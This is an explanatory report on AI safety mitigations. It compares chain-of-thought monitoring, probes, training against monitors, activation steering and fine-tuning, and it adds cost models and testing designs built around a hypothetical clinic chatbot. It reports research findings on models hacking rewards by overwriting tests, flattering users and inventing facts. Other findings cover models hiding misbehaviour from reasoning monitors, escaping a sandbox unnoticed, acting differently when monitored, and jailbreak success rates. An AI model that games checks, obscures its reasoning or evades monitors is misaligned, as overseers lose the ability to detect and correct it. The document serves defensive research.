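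The weakness of the method is that the written reasoning need not contain everything that led to an action. A position paper from researchers at several AI companies and institutes, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), called it a promising but imperfect opportunity that might prove fragile. It asked developers to consider how their choices in building a model would affect it. (Penalising a model in training for what it writes is one such choice, and the next section deals with it.)

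By late 2026, there was more evidence that the opportunity to monitor models through their written reasoning was shrinking. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured two abilities that make this reasoning less informative: solving problems without writing the steps down, and controlling what the reasoning contains. The first improved as the underlying models became better at predicting text and with some changes to their design. The second could increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text written by other models. OpenAI calls these imperfect measures of how well monitoring works, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

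### Why monitoring is getting harder

AISI has measured similar changes in models before their release. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it works as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

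凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) cites the report's finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any steps, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. A model that can do this much work in its activations could in principle do a fair amount of planning there too, although solving a maths problem is different from planning to deceive someone.

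Newer models were also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, but they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models do it without being told to.

In a third experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Another recent model, which AISI calls only DERWENT, reached 32%.

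The 45% excludes the runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which were 64% of the total, so about 16% of all its runs ended in an unnoticed escape. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions, so a stronger sandbox helps the monitor as well as blocking the agent directly. Even so, the comparison with earlier models suggests that monitoring actions alone is becoming less reliable, at the same time as reasoning is becoming less informative.

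凤凰网科技 reports that models sometimes performed differently depending on whether they were being monitored. If so, a low rate of misbehaviour in a monitored sample may not hold for the rest of the traffic.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as a core approach because developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended. It is sensible for developers to use more than one kind of evidence. Probes are the obvious addition, since they read a model's activations, which are present even when the model writes nothing down. It is less clear how long probes will remain reliable. Alfano and colleagues tested theirs only against users with harmful aims, and they leave open whether such a probe would work on a model deliberately trying to evade it.

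## Using monitors and steering during training

The clinic's monitor catches 108 of every 120 dangerous answers about missed doses, but it does nothing to make the chatbot give fewer of them. An obvious next step is to train against the monitor by subtracting a penalty from the chatbot's reward whenever the monitor flags an answer:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda F$$

Here *F* is 1 for a flagged answer and 0 otherwise, and *λ* is the size of the penalty. The method can target behaviours that an ordinary reward measures badly, such as sycophancy.

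The monitor may raise fewer flags during training because the chatbot has stopped recommending double doses, or because it now recommends them in ways the monitor misses. The 12 dangerous answers that the monitor missed earn the full reward, so training may make answers like them more common. Whichever has happened, the 90% detection rate that the developer measured beforehand no longer applies. The developer can't tell from the monitor alone whether training has fixed the chatbot or only stopped the monitor from working.

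### Penalties in three training tasks

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this on Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model. They trained it with reinforcement learning on three tasks, each with a loophole that the model found without being prompted to cheat.

| Task | What earns reward | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
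| Programming problems | Passing the tests | Overwriting the tests |
| Questions from patients who suggest a diagnosis, wrong half the time | Agreeing with a physician, or half as much for agreeing with a mistaken patient | Sycophancy |
| Short biographies | Detail, accuracy and quality | Inventing facts |

The researchers ran each setting with ten random seeds, because hacking can appear early, late or not at all. One monitor was a probe trained on data from other tasks, and the other was a much larger language model used as a judge. The model being trained wrote no reasoning before its answers, so the experiment did not test monitors that read reasoning.

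On the programming task, most runs still ended in hacking when the only consequence of a flag was a penalty. A run counted as hacking if hacks outnumbered correct solutions at some point, or if the model almost stopped solving problems. With the loophole disabled, models trained against the judge solved slightly more problems than before training, and models trained against the probe solved slightly fewer. Both groups did much worse than models trained without the loophole from the start.

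For comparison, the researchers simulated monitors by randomly flipping a share of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy did as well as or better than real ones with the same or higher accuracy. Unlike the errors of real monitors, random errors have no pattern for a model to learn.

The rewards show why a random monitor can work. A successful hack earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles, and a flag costs 3 points. Honest attempts solved about 35% of the problems around the time hacking took off. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, the average rewards are

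$$\text{hack: } 3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8, \qquad \text{honest attempt: } 0.35 \times 3 + 0.5 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25$$

so honesty pays better. By the same arithmetic, hacking pays better once accuracy falls below about 82.5%. A real monitor may start above that level and drop below it as the model changes.

A penalty can stop the hacking and still damage the monitor. Wong and colleagues trained another probe on hacks from three earlier runs of the programming task, and a penalty based on it suppressed hacking in new runs. On the same text, the probe's scores, which range from 0 to 1, were on average 0.32 lower for the trained model's activations than for the original model's. The probe was therefore a much weaker check after training, even though the model was mostly behaving well.

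*The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) also found mixed outcomes in a different programming environment. Models trained against probes for deception either stayed honest or learned to hide their deception.

### Penalising or dropping flagged answers

A developer can drop flagged answers from the training data instead of penalising them. The model then learns nothing from those answers, and the training signal carries less information about what the monitor flags.

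With probes, dropping completely prevented the fall in scores. However, it didn't always prevent hacking, because the model could still learn from hacks the probe had missed from the start. With judges, dropping had no advantage over a penalty.

The size of the penalty involves a similar tradeoff. As the monitor's share of the total reward grew, the models hacked less, but the probe's scores tended to fall more. The first relationship was much stronger than the second (correlations of 0.65 and 0.24 in absolute value). Small or infrequent penalties did nothing to stop the hacking. The largest penalty, scaled to the monitor's score, left models giving only wrong answers in 40% of runs.

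Training on easier problems also reduced hacking, with or without a monitor. Without one, every run hacked on the hard problems, where the model's initial success rate was 20%, but only 60% of runs hacked on an easier set, where it was 49%. Honest attempts probably earned enough reward on the easier set to compete with the shortcut.

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the other two tasks. They lowered the monitors' thresholds to catch more hacks, added easier problems, dropped the answers the probe flagged and used a more capable judge. The last column compares the hacking rate with that of a model trained without a monitor.

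| Task and monitor | Effect of a simple penalty | Change with the improved design |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, probe | None | −22.4 points |
| Medical questions, judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biographies, probe | None | −9 points |
| Biographies, judge | None | −86.2 points |

On the medical questions, both improved designs reduced sycophancy to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe version lost 1.2 points of performance, and the judge version lost none. The improved judge also stopped the hacking in biographies.

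The probe detected only about 30% of the hacks that appeared during training on biographies, compared with 68% in its own training data. Easier problems and dropping flagged answers made its results slightly worse there, so these improvements don't work everywhere. The experiments also covered only one small model and loopholes that the researchers knew in advance, which is an easier problem than a developer faces when the next shortcut is unknown.

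### Penalties on written reasoning

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning is especially easy to spoil, because a model can change what it writes without changing what it does. Google saw this by accident in a training run where a penalty for shortcuts also covered the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, reproduced in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

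Google also reports that features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, so the fall of 61% could mislead anyone who read only the reasoning into seeing a success. If hacks increased by the same proportion, those that the model did not acknowledge roughly quadrupled, while those it did acknowledge fell by only about a tenth.

This was one small run, which Google did not use for any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't cover the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which gives the result more weight.

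In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI showed that penalising a model for what a monitor finds in its reasoning can leave the bad behaviour in place and make the reasoning misleading. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* (2026) reproduced the effect on open models.

Other developers have made the same mistake as Google. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that graders had seen the reasoning (the "chain of thought", or CoT) during part of the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but kept its policy against grading reasoning. Anthropic had exposed the reasoning in 8% of training episodes for three Claude models, according to Redwood Research's *A review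 of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

Redwood Research, an outside safety group, reviewed OpenAI's analysis and mostly agrees with it. The affected grader scored only 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training runs, and OpenAI's tests rule out a large effect, but they are less informative about rare statements. Suppose the model mentioned a worrying goal in one of every thousand affected runs and got a lower score each time. It could learn to leave the goal out without changing its general monitorability score. Redwood Research puts the chance that training suppressed such evidence at perhaps 3%.

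Keeping the reasoning away from the grader helps but may not be enough. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, Drori, Marks and colleagues (2026) trained models against monitors that saw only the final output, and the reasoning could still become misleading. They give two causes:

- A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may generalise this to its reasoning.
- Safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer also reinforces the reasoning that came before it.

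Reasoning can become less informative even without a monitor in training. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) found that a monitor's accuracy fell sharply on two of three tasks when the reward measured only task success. Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward made the drops worse and spread them to all three tasks. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, models trained with a common penalty for moving too far from the original model hacked the reward while their reasoning described honest work. The accidental penalties at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore one of several possible causes when a model's reasoning stops matching its actions.

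### Steering towards the fault during training

Steering can also change what a model learns. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced preventative steering. The developer adds a steering vector that points towards the unwanted trait while fine-tuning the model on flawed data, then removes the vector after training.

This follows the same logic as inoculation prompting but uses the vector instead of the instruction. The clinic could teach its chatbot the friendly style of the old chat logs this way, adding the vector for bad dosing advice during training and removing it afterwards.

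The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with data that taught malice, sycophancy or hallucination. It reduced all three traits and preserved general knowledge better than steering the model away from them after training. When the data was designed to teach a trait, steering at one layer was not always enough, but steering at several layers kept the trait close to its original level.

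Preventative steering doesn't tie the behaviour to the words of an instruction, which may make accidental triggers less likely than with inoculation prompting. But a prompt that moves the activations in the same direction as the steering vector could in principle bring the behaviour back. The developer should therefore test the trained model on prompts that used to provoke the behaviour, both with and without the steering vector.

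Developers can instead steer only the copy of the model that the trained model learns from. The finished model then needs no steering, so they can deploy it with ordinary software. The best method against sycophancy in the automated search by Chen, Wen and Kirchner used this approach.

### Training a model to tolerate steering

If the developer does want to steer in production, training can reduce the side effects. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, call their method KL-then-steer. It trains the model so that steering hardly changes its answers to harmless prompts, by minimising

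$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_v(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x)\big) \right]$$

where *p* gives the original model's next-token probabilities for prompt *x*, and *p*ᵥ gives those of the trained model with steering vector *v* added. The KL divergence *D* measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ and is zero if they are identical. During training, the researchers varied the vector and its strength, and left it out of some batches so that the model would also work normally without steering.

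Steering still had a strong effect on jailbreak prompts, although the training could have made the model ignore steering altogether. This is apparently because the training used general questions, which differ from jailbreaks.

The best version prevented 44% of the jailbreaks that worked on the original Llama-2-7B chat model and lowered its score on a conversation benchmark by only 1.5%. The same trained model also tolerated steering with a vector against sycophancy. At a given steering strength, it chose the user's suggested answer less often and the correct answer more often.

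The method is most useful when a probe decides which prompts to steer, because the probe makes mistakes. The researchers' probe had to read layer 20 of 32, the earliest layer at which it recognised more than 60% of ordinary benchmark questions as safe, so many harmless prompts would be steered too. Goyal and Daumé later found that steering vectors can also weaken a model's resistance to jailbreaks while hardly changing its general abilities, and a conversation benchmark would not detect this side effect.

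### Steering written into the weights

A developer can also make some kinds of steering permanent. To remove direction *v* (of length 1) from everything that a weight matrix *W* adds to the residual stream, the developer replaces the matrix with

$$W' = (I - v v^{\top})\,W$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. Doing this for every matrix that writes to the residual stream removes the direction at every layer. The model then runs on ordinary software, and anyone who downloads it gets the change as well.

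*Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, tested whether embedded steering survives further training. The study used five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and two kinds of further training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. It tested one steering change that suppressed refusals and another that shortened answers. Both weakened when the new training data contradicted them, but otherwise lasted.

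Whether the edit removed or added a direction, further training reversed less than 2% of the change, even when much of the old behaviour returned. The models seem to have learned other ways to produce that behaviour. A developer who inspected only the weights would conclude that the fix was intact when it had partly stopped working.

Neither change was a safety fix, so the study doesn't show how long a safety fix would last. But if the clinic removes the direction for bad dosing advice and later trains the model on logs in which staff recommend double doses, it should expect the bad advice to return. It needs to repeat the behavioural tests after every round of training.

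### Working rules

The developer should keep at least one monitor out of training, preferably one that works differently from the monitor used in the reward. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, training models against one judge reduced its accuracy by 43% and the accuracy of three judges not used in training by 30–34%. A second judge is therefore a poor backup for the first. For the clinic, a pharmacist reading a random sample of unflagged answers would be a better check. The developer should also consult the reserved monitor rarely, because repeatedly choosing the version it flags least amounts to slowly training against it.

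Accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor way to choose a monitor for training. The four judges that Wong and colleagues compared did about equally well before training, but models trained against the most capable judge later solved 19.4% of the problems, while those trained against the original judge solved 12.7%. Letting judges reason before giving a verdict helped one and made another worse. Developers can learn more from a short trial run in which people check some of the answers at the end. Afterwards, they should measure the monitor's detection rate again before using it in production.

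Developers should keep written reasoning out of the reward and enforce this with an automated check, since OpenAI needed such a check to discover that it had let reasoning into the reward by mistake. Further training seems able to partly repair a model that has learned to evade a monitor of its reasoning. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), the monitor at first caught only 1.4% of such a model's hacks. One kind of further training raised this to 54.5%, but the monitor then also flagged 20.1% of the runs without a hack.

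If the developer trains against a monitor, the evidence favours dropping flagged answers when the monitor is a probe, and using a strong judge with a low threshold when it is a language model. Both recommendations rest mainly on one 4-billion-parameter model. Closing the loophole itself is safer where possible. For example, a coding agent that can't edit its tests can't earn reward by overwriting them, so the developer can save the monitor for problems that are harder to prevent.

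## Comparing costs and results, and choosing

Most experiments compare versions of the same method, such as one steering vector with another. That helps developers who have already picked a method, but not those still choosing between methods. A few studies have tried different methods on the same model.

### One misaligned model, two repairs

Gulati and Raval tried to repair the copy of Gemma3-4B that they had trained on racist answers to photographs. On image questions, the copy's misalignment score was 70.71 out of 100, compared with 1.37 for the original model.

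To repair the model, they first fine-tuned it on about 2,000 harmless examples. These came from an unrelated subject, because a developer may not know which data caused the damage. The score fell to 40.79.

Gulati and Raval's other repair was steering, in which they averaged the difference between the damaged model's activations and the original's, and subtracted that average at one layer. At a strength of 1.1, the score was about 55 at both layer 20 and layer 25. At 1.7, it fell to 50.36 at layer 20 but was 69.09 at layer 25, almost as bad as with no steering. They suspect that the stronger steering at layer 25 had started to garble the answers. According to *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), the usable strength also depends on how much loss of ability the developer will accept.

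Fine-tuning did better here, but both repairs left the score far above 1.37. The comparison used one small model and one judge, and it didn't include a monitor. The steering score of 50.36 is also the best of several settings. Building the vector requires the original model, so a developer who could build it could also just go back to that model.

### Prompting is hard to beat

Adding an instruction to the prompt takes almost no effort, so a developer should try it before any of the three methods. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning and steering on two Gemma 2 models. The models had to work one of 500 concepts into their answers to ordinary questions. The overall score, from 0 to 2, is the harmonic mean of a judge's marks for use of the concept, relevance to the question and fluency, so a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero.

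The researchers also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in a text. The last column gives the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher score than a text without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Adding the concept (0–2) | Detecting the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 | – |
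| ReFT-r1 (trained steering) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

The probe's direction was among the best for detection but among the worst for steering. A developer who has a clean direction for a fault may therefore find it more useful for monitoring than for steering.

Later work narrowed the gap. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled data to choose sparse autoencoder features and came close to the LoRA score, but still scored below prompting. When Yang and colleagues counted a wider range of side effects, no steering method beat a good prompt.

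These tests are a limited guide to reducing harm, because adding a concept is a different task from suppressing a harmful behaviour. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) also objects that AxBench took its concepts from automatic descriptions of autoencoder features, not from defined behaviours.

In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors on pairs of answers with and without a concept, then used them in reverse to suppress it. Prompting still did better under normal conditions, scoring 1.258 against the vectors' 1.031 on Gemma 3 27B. The vectors did better when users told the model to ignore its instructions. In a test with 20 simple rules for answers, the prompt scored 0.275 and the vector 0.734. On the 12-billion-parameter version, the scores were 0.427 and 0.870.

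This suggests that a vector would also hold up better against a contrary sentence from the user than Meek and colleagues' written rules did, although following a format rule is much easier than not cheating when cheating would help. The choice of layer mattered here too, since on Gemma 2 9B the vector clearly beat the prompt at one layer and fell slightly short of it at another.

### The closest thing to a three-way test

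No published experiment seems to test fine-tuning, steering and monitoring separately on the same model and behaviour. Guan, Chen and Pan come closest in *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026). They used the same 5,406 pairs of safe and unsafe answers for DPO, the preference training described earlier, and for three kinds of steering. They then added a monitor that replaced flagged answers with a refusal.

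The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-14B, averaged over two jailbreaks. One is an instruction to play an amoral character, and the other is an instruction not to use the usual refusal phrases. "Flow" steering uses a small trained network to move activations from unsafe towards safe in several steps. The last two columns show the results after further training on 20,000 ordinary, harmless examples.

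| Fix | Jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless requests refused | Jailbreaks, after further training | Refusals, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 3.2% | 63.3% | 10.0% |
| Difference in means | 22.5% | 4.4% | 63.3% | 10.0% |
| Flow steering | 15.7% | 6.4% | 63.9% | 11.6% |
| DPO | 5.8% | 5.2% | 50.0% | 10.8% |
| Flow steering and monitor | 3.8% | 8.0% | 5.6% | 12.8% |
| DPO and monitor | 2.1% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 12.4% |

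DPO was the best single fix, but it lost most of its benefit when the model was trained further. The monitor kept working because it doesn't depend on the weights of the model it checks. But it needed a lot of compute, because the researchers got the activations for its probe by running every exchange through a separate model with 32 billion parameters, more than twice the size of the one under test. In a similar test on a smaller model, a text monitor with 4 billion parameters did at least as well.

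The experiment didn't test a monitor on its own, so it can't show whether the developer needed DPO. The attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas a determined attacker would adapt to the monitor. The steering may also have been too weak. In a separate trial with less training data, a stronger setting of flow steering cut the jailbreak success rate on the 14-billion-parameter model from 32% to 17%. Stronger steering did not help the difference-in-means method, however. At one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest push in the "safe" direction raised the success rate from 39% to 62%.

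Steering had an advantage when good examples were scarce. On the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the jailbreaks worked 35% of the time with no fix. With 200 carefully filtered pairs, flow steering lowered this to 27% and DPO only to 34%. DPO overtook steering at about 1,000 pairs, and with all 5,406 it lowered the rate to 0.3%. But the model then refused 69% of the harmless requests in a test designed to provoke over-refusal, up from 48%.

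### Why the scores don't convert

A fix that changes the model lowers the rate of a behaviour, while a monitor catches a share of the cases. Gulati and Raval's score is a third kind of number, because it rises with the severity of the answers as well as their frequency. If the monitor blocks what it flags, the first two fit together like this:

$$\text{harmful answers that reach users} = r\,(1-d)$$

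Here *r* is the rate at which the model produces harmful answers and *d* is the monitor's detection rate. If training lowers the clinic chatbot's rate of dangerous answers from 12% to 3%, patients receive as many dangerous answers as they would if the rate stayed at 12% and a monitor caught 75% of them.

But a developer can't measure *r* and *d* in separate experiments and multiply them, because a fix changes which harmful answers are left. In the table above, the monitor removed 64% of the harmful answers that the DPO model gave before further training and 92% of those it gave afterwards. DPO had probably dealt with the easy cases first. The developer should also count a fix's unnecessary refusals and a monitor's false alarms on the same set of harmless requests, because both deprive users of good answers.

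### A cost model

The cost of a mitigation over *n* months is roughly

$$C = F + n\,(k\,T + A\,c)$$

where *F* is the one-off cost, *k* the extra computing cost per token, *T* the number of tokens per month, *A* the number of alarms that people review each month and *c* the cost of one review.

Take a service that pays $100,000 a month to run its model. Everything in this list is an assumption, and a developer should replace it with real figures:

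- The service handles 5 million exchanges a month, so each costs 2 cents.
- The monitor flags 0.05% of exchanges, which is 2,500 a month. A person spends two minutes on each, at $60 an hour, so a review costs $2.
- A monitor costs $5,000 to set up if it is a general model with a written policy, and $20,000 if it needs training.
- Fine-tuning costs $21,400. This includes $5,000 for people to check 2,500 training examples, $2,000 for training runs and $8,000 for two weeks of an engineer's time. Re-testing takes another $6,400, to generate and judge 60,000 answers and have people check 2,000 of the verdicts.

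The figures for computing overhead are better supported. Running a second model as large as the first doubles the compute. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers added 23%, and its later cascade of a probe and a text classifier would add somewhat under 1%, rounded up to 1% here.

| Option | One-off | Computing per month | Review per month | First year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full second model | $5,000 | $100,000 | $5,000 | $1,265,000 |
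| Classifiers with 23% overhead | $20,000 | $23,000 | $5,000 | $356,000 |
| Cascade with 1% overhead | $20,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 | $92,000 |
| One fine-tune with re-testing | $21,400 | – | – | $21,400 |

With the cascade, human review costs five times as much as computing. If the cascade flagged 1% of exchanges instead of 0.05%, reviewing the resulting 50,000 alarms a month would cost as much as running the whole service. Past a certain point, a developer saves more by reducing false alarms, or by letting software handle most of them, than by making the monitor faster.

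Fine-tuning one model is cheap, but the developer has to repeat it for each new version. Four new versions a year would bring the cost to $85,600, close to that of the cascade, although the developer would also have to retrain the cascade's probe each time. On these assumptions, steering has a one-off cost of about $14,600, not much less than fine-tuning one model. It avoids the training runs and most of the example checking, but the developer still has to re-test the model because steering changes its answers.

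The number of users also matters, because re-testing costs the same however few there are. If the monthly bill is below about $1,300, even a full second model used as a monitor costs less in its first year than one fine-tune. A small clinic may therefore do best with a monitor that would be far too expensive for a large service.

### The three methods side by side

The times in this table are rough estimates for a team that already has the necessary access and a test set.

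| | Fine-tuning | Activation steering | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Mostly one-off, but again for each model version | Low per token; re-testing is the main cost | Grows with traffic and with alarms |
| Time to deploy | Days to weeks | Hours to days | Hours with a written policy, weeks for a trained probe |
| Reversibility | Only with the old weights | Immediate | Immediate |
| Access needed | The weights, or a provider's training service | The activations, while the model runs | Text, or activations for a probe |
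| Typical failure | The behaviour stays in some contexts, or returns after later training | Too little effect, or changes in other behaviours | Missed cases, or too many false alarms |
| How the failure shows | Clean tests, then harm when prompts resemble the training data | Garbled text, shifts in tone, jailbreaks that work more often | Harm in random samples of unflagged answers; a growing review queue |

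The last row matters most to anyone judging a fix, because the figure a developer is most likely to report shows none of these failures. A fine-tuned model can still pass the test it was trained for. A steered model can score well on the target behaviour while others change, as Ong and colleagues found across 67 behaviours. A monitor's log does not include the cases it missed.

### A rare, catastrophic misuse

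Suppose the service's model knows enough biology to help someone make a weapon. Perhaps a few dozen of 60 million exchanges a year are serious attempts to get that help, and one success could be disastrous. Whether a persistent attacker can find any way past the safeguards therefore matters much more than the average rate of harm.

The cost model has to include the damage from a successful attack. If one successful attack would cost society $10 million, the cascade pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of one by about one percentage point. If it would cost $1 billion, even the full second model pays for itself if it lowers that chance by only 0.13 percentage points. Spending on monitoring is easy to justify in this case, as long as the monitor catches attackers who are trying to avoid it.

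The sensible choice is to combine training the model to refuse, a monitor that blocks answers as the model writes them, and later review for patterns across conversations. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), developers typically use several layers like this and test them separately and together. Separate tests locate the weak layer, and joint tests can expose weaknesses that appear only when the layers interact. The developer can also restrict the most sensitive abilities to verified users, such as biologists at known institutions.

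Steering is not very useful here. There is little evidence that it works against adaptive attackers, and a steering vector added for another purpose can make jailbreaks easier. The developer should therefore repeat the jailbreak tests before steering this model for any purpose, even to make its tone friendlier.

### A common, mild fault

Now suppose the model flatters users in 20% of its answers. It praises weak essays and agrees when users insist on a mistake. Each case does little harm, but it happens a million times a month.

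A monitor is the wrong main tool for reducing flattery. Blocking a fifth of all answers would ruin the service. Regenerating each flagged answer would cost about $20,000 a month, nearly the price of a fine-tune, and the new answer might also flatter the user.

The developer should start by instructing the model to be candid, since most users won't try to override the instruction. If that isn't enough, fine-tuning is a good fit, because sycophancy occurs across all subjects and examples are easy to collect. Some examples should show a user who is right, as in A3's training data. The developer should expect modest results, since Chen, Wen and Kirchner's automated researchers had more trouble fixing sycophancy than any other failure.

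Steering could fill in until the next version of the model is ready. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that sycophancy has a distinct signature in the activations, which is encouraging for both steering and probes. It also describes steering as good at changing mood but unreliable for constraints that involve facts. A steering vector might therefore remove the gushing tone while the model still agrees that a wrong answer is right. The developer should score tone and agreement with wrong answers separately.

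Monitoring is still useful for measuring how often the fault occurs. Judging 2,000 randomly chosen answers costs about $40 at the assumed price and gives the rate to within two percentage points, apart from the judge's own errors. A monthly sample would show whether the fault is gradually returning.

### An agent that cheats on tasks

When an agent edits its tests instead of fixing the program, the first step is to make the tests read-only. Faulty environments can have serious consequences. Meek and colleagues, citing the evaluation group METR, attribute the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face largely to badly configured training environments that the agents exploited for reward.

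Some loopholes will remain, and written rules like those of Meek and colleagues are the obvious next step. If users can add their own instructions and the developer has access to the activations, steering is worth trying as a second layer. This is probably the best of the three cases for steering, because Meek and colleagues have shown that it works on realistic coding tasks.

A monitor works well here because cheating is common enough for most alarms to be correct. Suppose the agent completes 10,000 runs a month and cheats in 5% of them. A monitor with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2% raises 640 alarms, of which 450 are correct. The system can hold back the flagged runs and retry the tasks, or send the runs to an engineer. Reviewing all 640 at ten minutes each would take engineers about 107 hours a month, so it makes sense to automate the first check.

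Fine-tuning needs the most care of the options for this fault, because the examples have to come from agent tasks rather than chat, and training against the monitor carries the risks that Wong and colleagues found.

### Models with public weights

All three choices change if the developer publishes the weights, because users can then run the model without the monitor or the steering vector. Both can still help cooperative users. A hospital that downloads the clinic's chatbot would probably want a monitor for dosing advice and could run one the developer supplies.

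Fine-tuning remains a good choice for the mild fault, because few people will bother to make a model flatter them. For the cheating agent, the developer can publish recommended rules, read-only test settings and a steering vector, but each company that uses the agent has to apply them.

Steering written into the weights stays with the model, but its effect can fade. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the behaviour again after any further training. If the weights are public, the people who download the model would have to do this testing.

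The catastrophic case is the hardest. Even well-meaning users may undo safety training, as the jump from 5.8% to 50% in Guan and colleagues' table shows, although Llama-3.1-8B lost much less in the same test. Users can also reverse unlearning, so it is no substitute. Removing dangerous material before training is harder to reverse, but it also removes abilities that are useful to legitimate researchers, and users can supply some of the missing material themselves. If tests show that the model would give serious help with a weapon once someone has removed its safeguards, the remaining option is to keep the weights private and offer access through a monitored service.

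## Testing whether the behaviour is gone, hidden or moved

The clinic's developer has trained a new version of the chatbot, and it no longer recommends double doses on the development questions. Before anyone looks at the reserved questions, the developer should freeze the model, the judge and the judge's instructions, and write down which results would count as a failure. Otherwise the developer could easily explain away a bad result.

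### Reserved questions, then matched prompts

The fixed and unfixed models answer the same reserved questions with the same settings, and the judge sees the answers in random order without knowing which model wrote them. The unfixed model is worth rerunning even if it already has a score, because the judge or the software may have changed since then. If it gave dangerous answers 12% of the time in spring and only 4% now, such a change has happened, and a score of 0% for the fixed model means little. Suppose the unfixed model gives 96 dangerous answers to 800 different questions and the fixed one gives none. By the rule of three, the fixed model's rate on questions like these is probably below 0.4%.

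The developer then repeats the questions with cues added, as Dubiński and colleagues did with their maritime questions. For the clinic, one question about a missed tablet could appear in six versions:

| Version of the question | What a dangerous answer would suggest |
|---|---|
| Plain | The fix failed |
| In the nurses' form | The fix missed a context |
| In the style of the old chat logs | A cue from the training data brings the advice back |
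| With the inoculation prompt in front | The fix created or left a trigger |
| With the opposite instruction in front | The trigger is the form of the instruction, not its meaning |
| With an unrelated instruction of similar length | Any added text disturbs the fix |

A small test can be informative because each question is compared with itself across versions. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, seven get a dangerous answer in the chat-log style but not in the plain version, and none does the reverse. If the style made no difference, a split that uneven, in either direction, would occur about once in 64 tests. The unfixed model also has to answer all six versions.

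### A grid of behaviours and contexts

Matched prompts test for the original fault. To find out whether the fix has made something else worse, the developer needs a grid with a row for each behaviour and a column for each context. The judge should score every answer on every behaviour, because an answer that avoids the double dose may contain a different mistake.

All the numbers in this grid are invented. Each cell gives the rate before and after the fix, in per cent, and the change in percentage points. Each rate comes from 500 different questions.

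| Behaviour | Plain chat | Nurses' form | With a photograph | Fifth turn of a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a double dose | 12.0 → 0.0 (−12.0) | 11.6 → 9.8 (−1.8) | 12.4 → 0.6 (−11.8) | 14.2 → 1.6 (−12.6) |
| Tells the patient to stop a medicine | 1.0 → 1.2 (+0.2) | 0.8 → 1.4 (+0.6) | 1.2 → 1.0 (−0.2) | 1.2 → 8.2 (+7.0) |
| Gives wrong advice on combining medicines | 3.0 → 2.8 (−0.2) | 3.2 → 3.6 (+0.4) | 4.0 → 3.4 (−0.6) | 3.6 → 4.2 (+0.6) |
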